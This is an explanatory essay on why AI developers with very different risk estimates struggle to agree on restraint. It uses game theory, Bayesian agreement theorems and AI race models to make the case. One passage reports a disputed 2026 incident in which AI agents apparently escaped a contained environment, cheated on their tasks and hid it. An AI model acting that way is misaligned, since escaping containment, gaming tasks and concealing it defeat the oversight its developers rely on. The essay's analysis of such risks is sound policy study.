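# Coordinating on AI Development When Actors Disagree About the Risk

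## Why different risk estimates make restraint hard to agree on

Coordination on AI development is the attempt by companies, governments and researchers to agree on how fast, and in what form, to build very powerful AI. As with other dangerous technologies, this is difficult because several actors can each build it without asking the others, and each has its own view of how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an outcome that ruins everyone, including those who built the system and those who held back.

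An actor's risk estimate is the probability it gives to catastrophe if AI development goes ahead in a stated way. AI researchers often call this "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Public estimates in the second half of 2026 covered nearly the whole scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave CNN a range of 10% to 20% in August. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview from 1 October,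 reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, is not worried about extinction "at all".

People whose risk estimates differ this much want different things from an agreement. Someone who puts the risk near zero sees restraint (deliberately developing more slowly, pausing, or not building a given kind of system) as giving up benefits for nothing, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain would accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it. The cautious cannot solve the problem by restraining only themselves, because the others would carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They thought a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere,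 would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

### What a risk estimate is, and why careful people differ

An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a risk estimate has to be a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. One traditional way to interpret this number is through betting. If someone's probability of rain tomorrow is 0.2, they would consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The rules of probability require a person's numbers to be consistent (rain and no rain must add up to 1), but they don't determine which number the person starts from.

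The betting test doesn't work for human extinction, since no winner could collect. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, ties a forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline, and waits. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a similar problem with this method. Hinton himself says that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called Hinton's range "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

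That reply has some force, because the passenger would make the same choice at 5% as at 20%, so a rough number is enough. But a company that stops building AI is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, whereas the passenger can avoid the risk by staying off the bus.

Risk estimates differ partly because people have different information. Staff at frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models, see systems and test results before anyone else. Outsiders may know more about other subjects that bear on the risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, accepts that people inside these companies are sincere in their fears, but doubts that they have much expertise in how the world works outside their technical field, particularly in how wars work. Talking should help when people disagree because they have different information.

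Disagreements that come from different starting assumptions are harder to resolve. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AI is on a dangerous course at 1% and a worrier puts it at 20%. Both then learn of an incident that they consider three times as likely if AI is on a dangerous course as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic moves to about 3% and the worrier to about 43%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 40.

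Actors who disagree about the risk may also disagree about what happened in a given incident. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin, a national security specialist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology. He says the agents organised themselves, broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, and concealed it. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the containment was badly designed and leaked. Martin's account is a reason to raise a risk estimate, while LeCun's is a reason to improve security engineering.

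People also mean different things by "doom". Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which humanity might survive. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, speaks of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One person could hold all three views without contradiction. Marcus sees many real dangers in AI but does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, now or anytime soon. He argues that even if a superintelligent AI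 did try, nobody has convincingly explained how that would end in human extinction.

Even one person's estimate can be hard to determine. In September, Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate and that only 1% would be silly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Six weeks later, the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. These estimates are difficult to reconcile, and a negotiator who wanted to know what Hinton believes would have to ask him again, specifying the event and the date.

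Interests affect both what people believe about the risk and what they are willing to say. Harford points out that people make forecasts to win attention or build a reputation as well as to inform decisions. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push; LeCun also runs an AI company, and Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. People can also understate their concern in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. An interest is not evidence that an estimate is wrong, but it gives rivals a reason to discount it, so estimates are a poor basis for negotiation.

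### Two games

Even if all these differences disappeared, restraint could still fail. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves or race, which means developing as fast as possible because a rival might get there first. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative.

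In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Even if A were quite sure that B would hold back, it would still do better by racing, so a deal needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty.

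An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs here in one number. Racing alone now brings 2 instead of 4:

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to restrain if B restrains, and to race if B races. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 3*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. This probability concerns B's behaviour and does not directly depend on how dangerous the technology is.

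A higher risk estimate could turn the 4 into a 2, because the winner of a race that ends in catastrophe suffers from it too. (It would lower other payoffs as well, but the table omits those changes for simplicity.) Two developers in the same situation can therefore face different games if their risk estimates differ. Suppose A is worried and B is not. B races whatever A does. A would hold back if it expected B to do the same, but if it realizes that B will race, it races too, and both end with 1. Two worried developers can also both end with 1 if neither is confident enough that the other is worried.

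Martin writes that the leading companies, which called for a slowdown in September 2026, see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Taken literally, that describes an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma the assurance would only make racing more tempting. Which game they are in depends on their actual payoffs, and their own account may make them seem more willing to slow down than they are. Martin also notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, with the market's reaction pulling against restraint.

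In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to cells of these tables: a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, a large shared loss when nobody does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that exploits a cooperator. The fifth is trust, which is *q*. A higher risk estimate mainly affects the shared loss and the gain from exploitation. It does little to reduce the loss to a company that restrains itself alone and loses customers. They also concede that being first may bring no great advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, companies have less incentive to race than the tables suggest. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic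 scenarios.

### Common knowledge and focal points

Confidence about a rival depends on what the rival knows and what the rival thinks others know. Suppose ten colleagues would all like to skip a Friday meeting, but none wants to be the only one missing. Their manager emails each of them privately to say that attendance is optional. All ten now know this, but Ana doesn't know whether Ben got the email, so she attends, and so does Ben. If the manager had told the whole team aloud, Ana would have heard the news, seen Ben hear it, and seen that Ben saw her hear it, and they could all have skipped the meeting.

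The announcement creates common knowledge, which means everyone knows the information, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The private emails convey the same information without creating common knowledge. If Coxon is right about executives who voice their fears only in private, the AI industry has resembled the emails more closely than the announcement.

Actors can have common knowledge that they all want to coordinate and still not know what to coordinate on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City on a given day, with no place or time arranged and no way to communicate. Most of his small, informal sample from around New Haven, Connecticut, chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, and each person expects the other to notice that,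 though it is otherwise no better a time to meet than half past two. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

Parties who cannot agree on the right limit for AI training might have to settle on one that they can all expect the others to accept. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, but defend the figure as a conservative choice. It may also be easier to agree on because it is a round power of ten.

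### Three questions to keep apart

"Agreement about AI risk" can refer to any of three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence about another.

1. Do the actors' risk estimates converge?
2. Does each actor know that the others' estimates have converged?
3. Do the actors agree on what to do?

Two developers can both come to estimate the risk at 30% and still keep racing, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma or because neither knows that the other has changed its mind. Actors can also agree on what to do while their estimates stay far apart. If one government puts the risk at 2% and another at 40%, but both consider anything above 1% intolerable, they can sign the same halt without either persuading the other. Scher and colleagues reason similarly. They think developers are not on track to solve how to control superintelligence, but they argue that even a 10% chance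 of extinction would justify stopping. They add that people who do not fear an AI takeover might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, misuse, or instability between states.

A sceptic gives up even less by accepting a safer design, one that lowers the danger while keeping most of the benefit. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% may refuse to abandon AI but still accept a design that makes it slightly less valuable.

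### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how high a risk estimate must be before restraint is an actor's best choice, but not whether real companies have the payoffs the model assumes. Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can give one group a public announcement and another group private messages, then compare what they do. But the participants are usually volunteers playing for modest sums, without the commercial or military pressures that companies and governments face.

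Surveys and forecasting studies measure how much risk estimates differ, and can track whether they converge after debate or new evidence. They are less useful for learning what someone who reports a 20% risk would give up to reduce it. The average of many guesses about an unprecedented event may also be inaccurate.

Historical cases involve real stakes and temptations to defect, but they are few, and each outcome has several possible causes. Historians may also write more about scientists who held back successfully than about those who tried and failed. The actions of AI developers and governments between 2023 and 2026 are the most direct evidence, because these are the actors in question. They are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because the actors' public statements serve commercial and diplomatic purposes, and promises made in the autumn of 2026 have been tested for only weeks.

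## Models of belief: when shared evidence brings estimates together

Suppose two AI labs both start with a risk estimate of 20%, and each then runs a private test. Lab A's result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Lab B's result is only half as likely if the danger is real. Bayes' rule is simplest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

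odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both labs start with an estimate of 20%, which means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Lab A's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it multiplies its odds by 4, gets 1, and now puts the risk at 50%. Lab B's evidence has a ratio of ½, so its odds fall to 0.125 and it puts the risk at 11%. If the labs share their results, each can multiply the original 0.25 by both 4 and ½. Both then get odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

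This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the danger was real, one result would not help you predict the other. If the labs had run nearly the same test on the same model, multiplying the ratios would count some evidence twice.

The labs may not need to show each other the results. If Lab B knows that Lab A started at 20% and now reports 50%, Lab B can work out that Lab A saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. It can then multiply its own odds by 4 and reach 33%. Companies that want to protect their secrets could therefore learn from each other's estimates alone, as long as each knows the other's starting estimate and trusts the new one.

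### Aumann's theorem

A person's prior is the probability they give to an event before receiving any private information, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have quite different information and never reveal it.

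To see why, imagine a list of every way the world could be, and call each one a state. A person's information sorts the states into groups, and the person knows which group contains the true state but not which state in that group it is. For two people, let *P* be the smallest set of states for which it is common knowledge that the true state is inside. *P* can be divided exactly into the first person's groups, and also into the second person's.

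If it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for event *E* is *q*₁, then it must be *q*₁ in every one of that person's groups inside *P*. For each such group *P*ⱼ, this means that

Pr(*E* and *P*ⱼ) = *q*₁ × Pr(*P*ⱼ)

Adding up the groups gives Pr(*E* and *P*) = *q*₁ × Pr(*P*), so *q*₁ is the probability of *E* given *P*. By the same argument, the second person's posterior, *q*₂, is also the probability of *E* given *P*. Because the two people share a prior, these probabilities are the same, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

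Two people can know each other's posterior probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which the event happens in states 1 and 4 and the true state is 1. Ruth can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, so her posterior is 1/2. Omar can tell only whether the state is 4. He knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his posterior is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior. But Omar cannot rule out state 3, in which Ruth would not know his posterior, so he cannot be sure that she knows it.

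Perfect common knowledge is rare outside face-to-face meetings. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the theorem to approximate common knowledge, including when messages are noisy. The two posteriors can then differ, but only within a bound that depends on how good the approximation is.

### Reaching agreement by talking

Ruth and Omar can close their gap by taking turns stating their estimates. Ruth says 1/2. Omar learns nothing from this, because she would say 1/2 in any state. Omar says 1/3, and Ruth learns that the state is not 4, because in state 4 he would have been certain. Ruth says 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now have known the state and said 0, so Omar rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

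Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are finitely many things each could have learned. They also showed that, for any number of steps, there is an example in which both sides repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step, when they agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that almost any finite sequence of stated estimates could come from two rational people with a common prior. For example, both could say 25% twice and then 75%. The only exception is a sequence in which one person states complete certainty and the other doesn't agree immediately. So if two AI companies keep repeating their estimates to each other, that doesn't prove either is being unreasonable.

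*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with probability 75%, and at most 1,000 to get within 10 points with probability 90%. These limits do not depend on how much each person knows. As long as the two are likely to be far apart, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε², and that average can never exceed 1. Aaronson had expected to find that honest people disagree because reaching agreement takes too long to be practical, but the result does not support that explanation.

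Calculating the right response to each message is harder. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes so many steps that he calls it impractical. He also points out that real arguments differ greatly from the model in how people expect each other to respond. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, having heard this, tells him she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but few people go into an argument about AI risk expecting the other person's next estimate to match their own on average.

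People can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two labs each privately learn the result of a fair coin toss, and a danger exists only if the two results match. Both labs estimate the chance of danger at 50%, so they agree immediately, and exchanging estimates reveals nothing about the tosses. If they shared their results, both would know whether the danger existed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found in 1982 that exchanging estimates and pooling evidence rarely lead to different answers in their model. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement guarantees accuracy. Roughly, each person's evidence must become less valuable once the other's is known. The coin example fails this condition because each result is useless without the other. The same would be true of two companies that each knew half of a dangerous recipe.

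### Averaging is not pooling

Most people do not work out what evidence must lie behind a colleague's number. They may just move some way towards it. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of this in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In each round, every person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates from the round before:

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*)

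Here *p*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s estimate in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives to *j*. Each person's weights are at least zero and add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own view, the estimates converge to a consensus, Σⱼ *s*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(0). Here *s*ⱼ is person *j*'s overall influence, which is higher when influential people give *j* more weight. The influences add up to 1 and satisfy *s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ.

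In the earlier example, Lab A starts at 50% and Lab B at 11%. Suppose Lab B gives 90% of the weight to its own estimate, while Lab A splits its weight equally between the two. After one round, Lab A is at 31% and Lab B is at 15%. They eventually agree on about 18%, because Lab B has five times as much influence. If the labs swap weightings, they agree on about 44%. The evidence supports 33% in both cases, so the consensus depends on how much weight each lab gives the other's estimate.

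Averaging also fails when nobody is stubborn. Suppose both labs had started at 20% and each had seen independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both would now be at 50%, and so would any weighted average of their estimates. But the pooled evidence gives odds of 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%. An average can never go outside the range of the individual estimates, even when everyone holds a different piece of evidence pointing the same way. Averaging can also give evidence too much weight. If ten people all take their estimate from one flawed test, the average counts that test ten times. If public estimates of AI risk began to cluster, that alone would not be a reason to trust the number they clustered around.

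### Different starting points

Suppose two actors start at 5% and 50% before either has seen any evidence. Both then see everything the two labs found, which has a combined likelihood ratio of 2, and they agree on what it means. The first moves to about 9.5% and the second to 67%. As in the earlier example of a sceptic and a worrier, the gap between them grows, from 45 percentage points to 57. The table shows the results for shared evidence of other strengths.

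| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Worrier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.6% | 33% | 31 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 67% | 57 |
| 19 | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.9% | 2 |

Shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the worrier's odds are 19 times the sceptic's in every row. The gap in percentage points depends on where the two estimates fall on the scale. For this pair, any reassuring evidence narrows the gap, but alarming evidence leaves the estimates closer than they started only if its likelihood ratio is above 19.

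Aumann's theorem relies on the assumption of a common prior, meaning that people start with the same probabilities before they receive different information. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that they should, since people who had always had exactly the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against the assumption, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily" about probabilities. But he did not think this was conclusive, since each might suspect the other of a systematic bias in reasoning.

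Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their starting probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. If companies can differ in their attitudes to risk, it is not obvious why they should have to start from the same estimate of it.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that honest truth-seekers with a common prior should not knowingly disagree, so something must be wrong in a typical disagreement. They think random influences explain part of it, along with each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. People object to such priors when criticising someone else, and Cowen and Hanson take this as a sign that most disagreement is dishonest.

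Hanson (2001) also argues, in *Why Common Priors*, that two people must have the same prior if each believes that the process that gave them their priors could just as easily have given them each other's. To keep a different prior, someone needs a reason to think that their own has a better origin. Both sides of the AI debate can offer such a reason. A safety researcher may say that sceptics have not studied the problem, and a sceptic may say that the field attracts people who were already worried. Evidence could bear on both claims, since they are about how people came to their views.

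Aaronson considers Hanson's argument and still rejects the common prior. He writes that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Someone can calculate what they would believe with another person's prior without being willing to adopt it. He concludes only that there may be more than one reasonable prior, not that all priors are equally reasonable. This seems the safer assumption for AI risk, where there are no past catastrophes to constrain anyone's prior. Differing priors do not make beliefs arbitrary, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" once people's priors differ. In the table, the sceptic's and the worrier's estimates always move in the same direction.

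### When people read the same evidence differently

A traditional reply to worries about priors is that enough evidence will overwhelm those priors. If two people watch the same long series of informative signals, and neither has ruled out the truth, both should end up believing it. This works if they know how the signals relate to the truth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that a very small doubt about that relationship can keep their beliefs apart forever.

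Suppose two people follow an endless public series of AI safety tests, each with either an alarming or a calm result. The first person expects about 70% of the results to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 30% if it is not. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each is nearly sure that their figures are right to within half a percentage point, but allows a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative and could produce any share of alarming results. If the share settles at 70%, the first person becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. The second person sees that 70% is outside the range they expected, concludes that the tests are uninformative, and returns to their starting estimate.

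Both can foresee this, and each expects to learn the truth while the other misses it. If their estimates start at 1/3 and 2/3, they stay at least 33 percentage points apart, whatever the share turns out to be.

Acemoglu and colleagues showed this effect for only some small doubts. In one standard set of cases, agreement survives if people think large surprises are extremely unlikely, as with a bell curve, and breaks down if they consider them more likely. They also found that beliefs can come close together for long periods before they separate. Since nobody will see an endless series of AI safety tests, one of their simpler examples is more useful in practice. Finding nuclear residue at three sites in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere suggests faulty instruments. Similarly, a sceptic who hears one AI alarm after another may, without being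 stubborn, start to doubt the alarms.

Sometimes a single piece of evidence moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have treated it as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, used probability theory to work out when it could be reasonable. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and both people agree on how it depends on that, it must move their beliefs in the same direction. If it also depends on another fact they disagree about, it can move their beliefs in opposite directions.

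Jern and colleagues discuss, as one example, a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies on whether it deters crime, and each group became more convinced of its own view. They imagine Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She thinks studies are reliable when the expert consensus is right and otherwise no better than a coin toss, because researchers tend to find what they expect. In their model, reading the two conflicting studies raises her confidence from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and his confidence that the death penalty deters crime falls from 20% to 12%.

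An experiment on nuclear power is closer to the AI case. Supporters and opponents read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each group became surer of its existing view about whether nuclear power was safe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have assumed that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, while opponents may have assumed that a safe plant does not break down. Someone who hears that an AI company caught its model breaking the rules could make either kind of assumption.

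Jern and colleagues tested whether people actually reason this way by giving 417 online participants a medical puzzle. All of them saw the same chart of how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. The rational response depended on what the two results indicated, which the researchers varied. Among participants who first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident in the first diagnosis when that was the right response, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident, which was wrong. The participants were only partly rational, on a puzzle in which they had no stake.

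The philosopher Kevin Dorst identifies a further limit on this explanation. On the standard theory, a rational person's current estimate must equal the average of what they expect to believe later. Alice may move away from Bob to her own surprise, but she cannot predict which way she will move. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that people often can predict this, for example when they choose what to read, and concludes that the standard theory is too strict. A defender of the standard theory would say that someone who knows a month at a safety lab will make them more worried should either be more worried now or distrust the month's effect on their judgment.

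### When an estimate serves the speaker's interests

Everything so far assumes that people say what they believe. Aumann notes that when two people tell each other their posteriors, these become common knowledge only if the two trust each other. Companies and governments have reasons to misstate their beliefs, because they can benefit from what others believe whether or not it is true. A company may want regulators to think that its product is safe, or investors to think that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. It might also welcome fear of AI if the resulting rules would burden smaller rivals more than itself. A country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country becomes worried enough to slow down, while the leading country gains if everyone else stays calm.

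Distrust can make shared evidence much less persuasive. Suppose Lab A has an 80% chance of seeing alarming evidence if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it is not. An honest alarm from Lab A has a likelihood ratio of 4, as before. But Lab B suspects that Lab A has something to gain from a scare, and would raise the alarm half the time even if it had seen nothing. Lab B then expects to hear an alarm with probability 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it is not. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and Lab B's estimate of the probability that the danger is real rises from 11% to only 16%, instead of 33%.

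Lab A may be honest, but the calculation uses only what Lab B suspects, so a false suspicion does as much damage as a true one. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* makes the same point about everyday arguments. Lab A can't fix the problem by insisting that it is honest, because a dishonest lab would insist too.

If Lab A instead reports that it found nothing alarming, Lab B has no reason to discount the report, because Lab B thinks Lab A is only tempted to exaggerate. More generally, listeners have no reason to discount a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, so a warning should be more persuasive from a company that would lose customers by giving it than from one that hopes to gain from regulation. But outsiders often cannot tell which kind of company is giving the warning, and they may disagree about it. The company's motive then becomes another fact, like the expert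 consensus in the death penalty example, that leads people to interpret the same words in opposite ways.

### Which evidence should bring estimates together

A test result should bring observers' estimates closer together if they can check it themselves and if they agreed beforehand how likely each result would be, both if AI were dangerous and if it were not. They need to agree beforehand because, once the result is in, a sceptic can decide that the test was badly designed, and a worrier can decide that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers have tried to find such tests by bringing disagreeing forecasters together. A lab could also let a rival rerun its experiment, so that the rival would not have to guess at the lab's motives.

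Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe does not meet these conditions. An incident that a company contained can reassure one person and alarm another. Years without a catastrophe should lower the estimate of someone who thought existing systems were dangerous, but should have little effect on the estimate of someone who expects danger only from far more capable systems. Statements by well-informed insiders are informative, though listeners will discount them according to what they think the insiders want. People do not agree on the likelihood ratio for arguments about how a superintelligent system would behave, and those who start far apart may stay there after hearing all of the arguments.

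For coordination, the level of each actor's estimate may matter more than the gap between them. In the table, shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 moves the sceptic from 5% to 50% and the worrier from 50% to 95%, so the gap stays at 45 percentage points. But a sceptic who would never have slowed down at 5% might do so at 50%, even though the worrier is now at 95%.

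## Models of racing: how high the estimated risk must be before restraint holds

An actor's risk estimate affects coordination only if it changes what the actor is prepared to do. How high the estimate must be to do that depends mostly on what the actor would gain by winning the race and lose by coming second. Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to find these thresholds. A simple example with invented numbers makes the models easier to follow.

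### An illustration with three zones

Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 45 points. If at least one races, there may be a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. If there is no catastrophe, a developer gets 100 for racing alone, 50 if both race, and 20 for holding back while the other races. A developer that estimates the risk of catastrophe at *p* therefore multiplies these last three values by 1 − *p*.

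| Outcome for the actor | Value | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| It races alone | 100(1 − *p*) | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| Both race | 50(1 − *p*) | 47.5 | 35 | 20 |
| Only the other races | 20(1 − *p*) | 19 | 14 | 8 |

A joint race and joint restraint are equally good for the actor when 50(1 − *p*) = 45, or *p* = 10%. Below 10%, the actor prefers a joint race. Breaking an agreement and keeping it are equally good when 100(1 − *p*) = 45, or *p* = 55%. Between 10% and 55%, the actor is in a prisoner's dilemma. It wants both sides to hold back but would break a promise to do so, so it wants an agreement with inspections and penalties. Above 55%, cheating is worse for the actor than keeping the agreement. The actor is then in an assurance game, and restraint holds if each side trusts the other enough.

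Two actors can coordinate despite different risk estimates if both estimates fall in the same zone. One at 15% and another at 50% both want an enforced agreement, while one at 60% and another at 95% can both rely on trust. An actor above 55% would also accept an enforced agreement, so any two actors above 10% could make one. That includes a pair at 12% and 90%, but not a pair at 8% and 12%, even though their estimates are only four points apart.

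If one developer puts the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 60%, both race, like the unworried and worried developers discussed earlier. Against a rival that races, the worried developer expects 20 points from racing and 8 from restraint, so it races despite its 60% estimate.

These two could still make a deal. Compared with a joint race, joint restraint leaves the optimist 2.5 points worse off and the worried developer 25 points better off. If the points stand for money, the worried developer could pay the optimist 5 and leave both better off by their own estimates. A safer design that raised the value of joint restraint from 45 to 49 would make the optimist prefer restraint to the race without a payment. Either way, the optimist would gain by cheating, so the deal would need enforcement.

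That safer design would lower the first threshold from 10% to 2%, but the second only from 55% to 51%. The second threshold is more sensitive to the reward for racing alone, and would fall to 25% if that reward were 60 instead of 100. This fits with the five conditions for cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed in 2019, which include a small gain for a company that exploits a cooperator.

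### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is an early and influential model of how much safety developers will give up to win an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

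A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *se*ε/µ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

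*s* = µ/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are more careful when capability matters more than corner-cutting (a high µ), when they dislike each other less, and when there are fewer of them.

More information makes the race more dangerous than this. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
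|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team has little need to cut safety if it is far ahead, but it cuts safety sharply if the second team is close behind. Taken at face value, this is an argument for AI companies to keep their progress secret.

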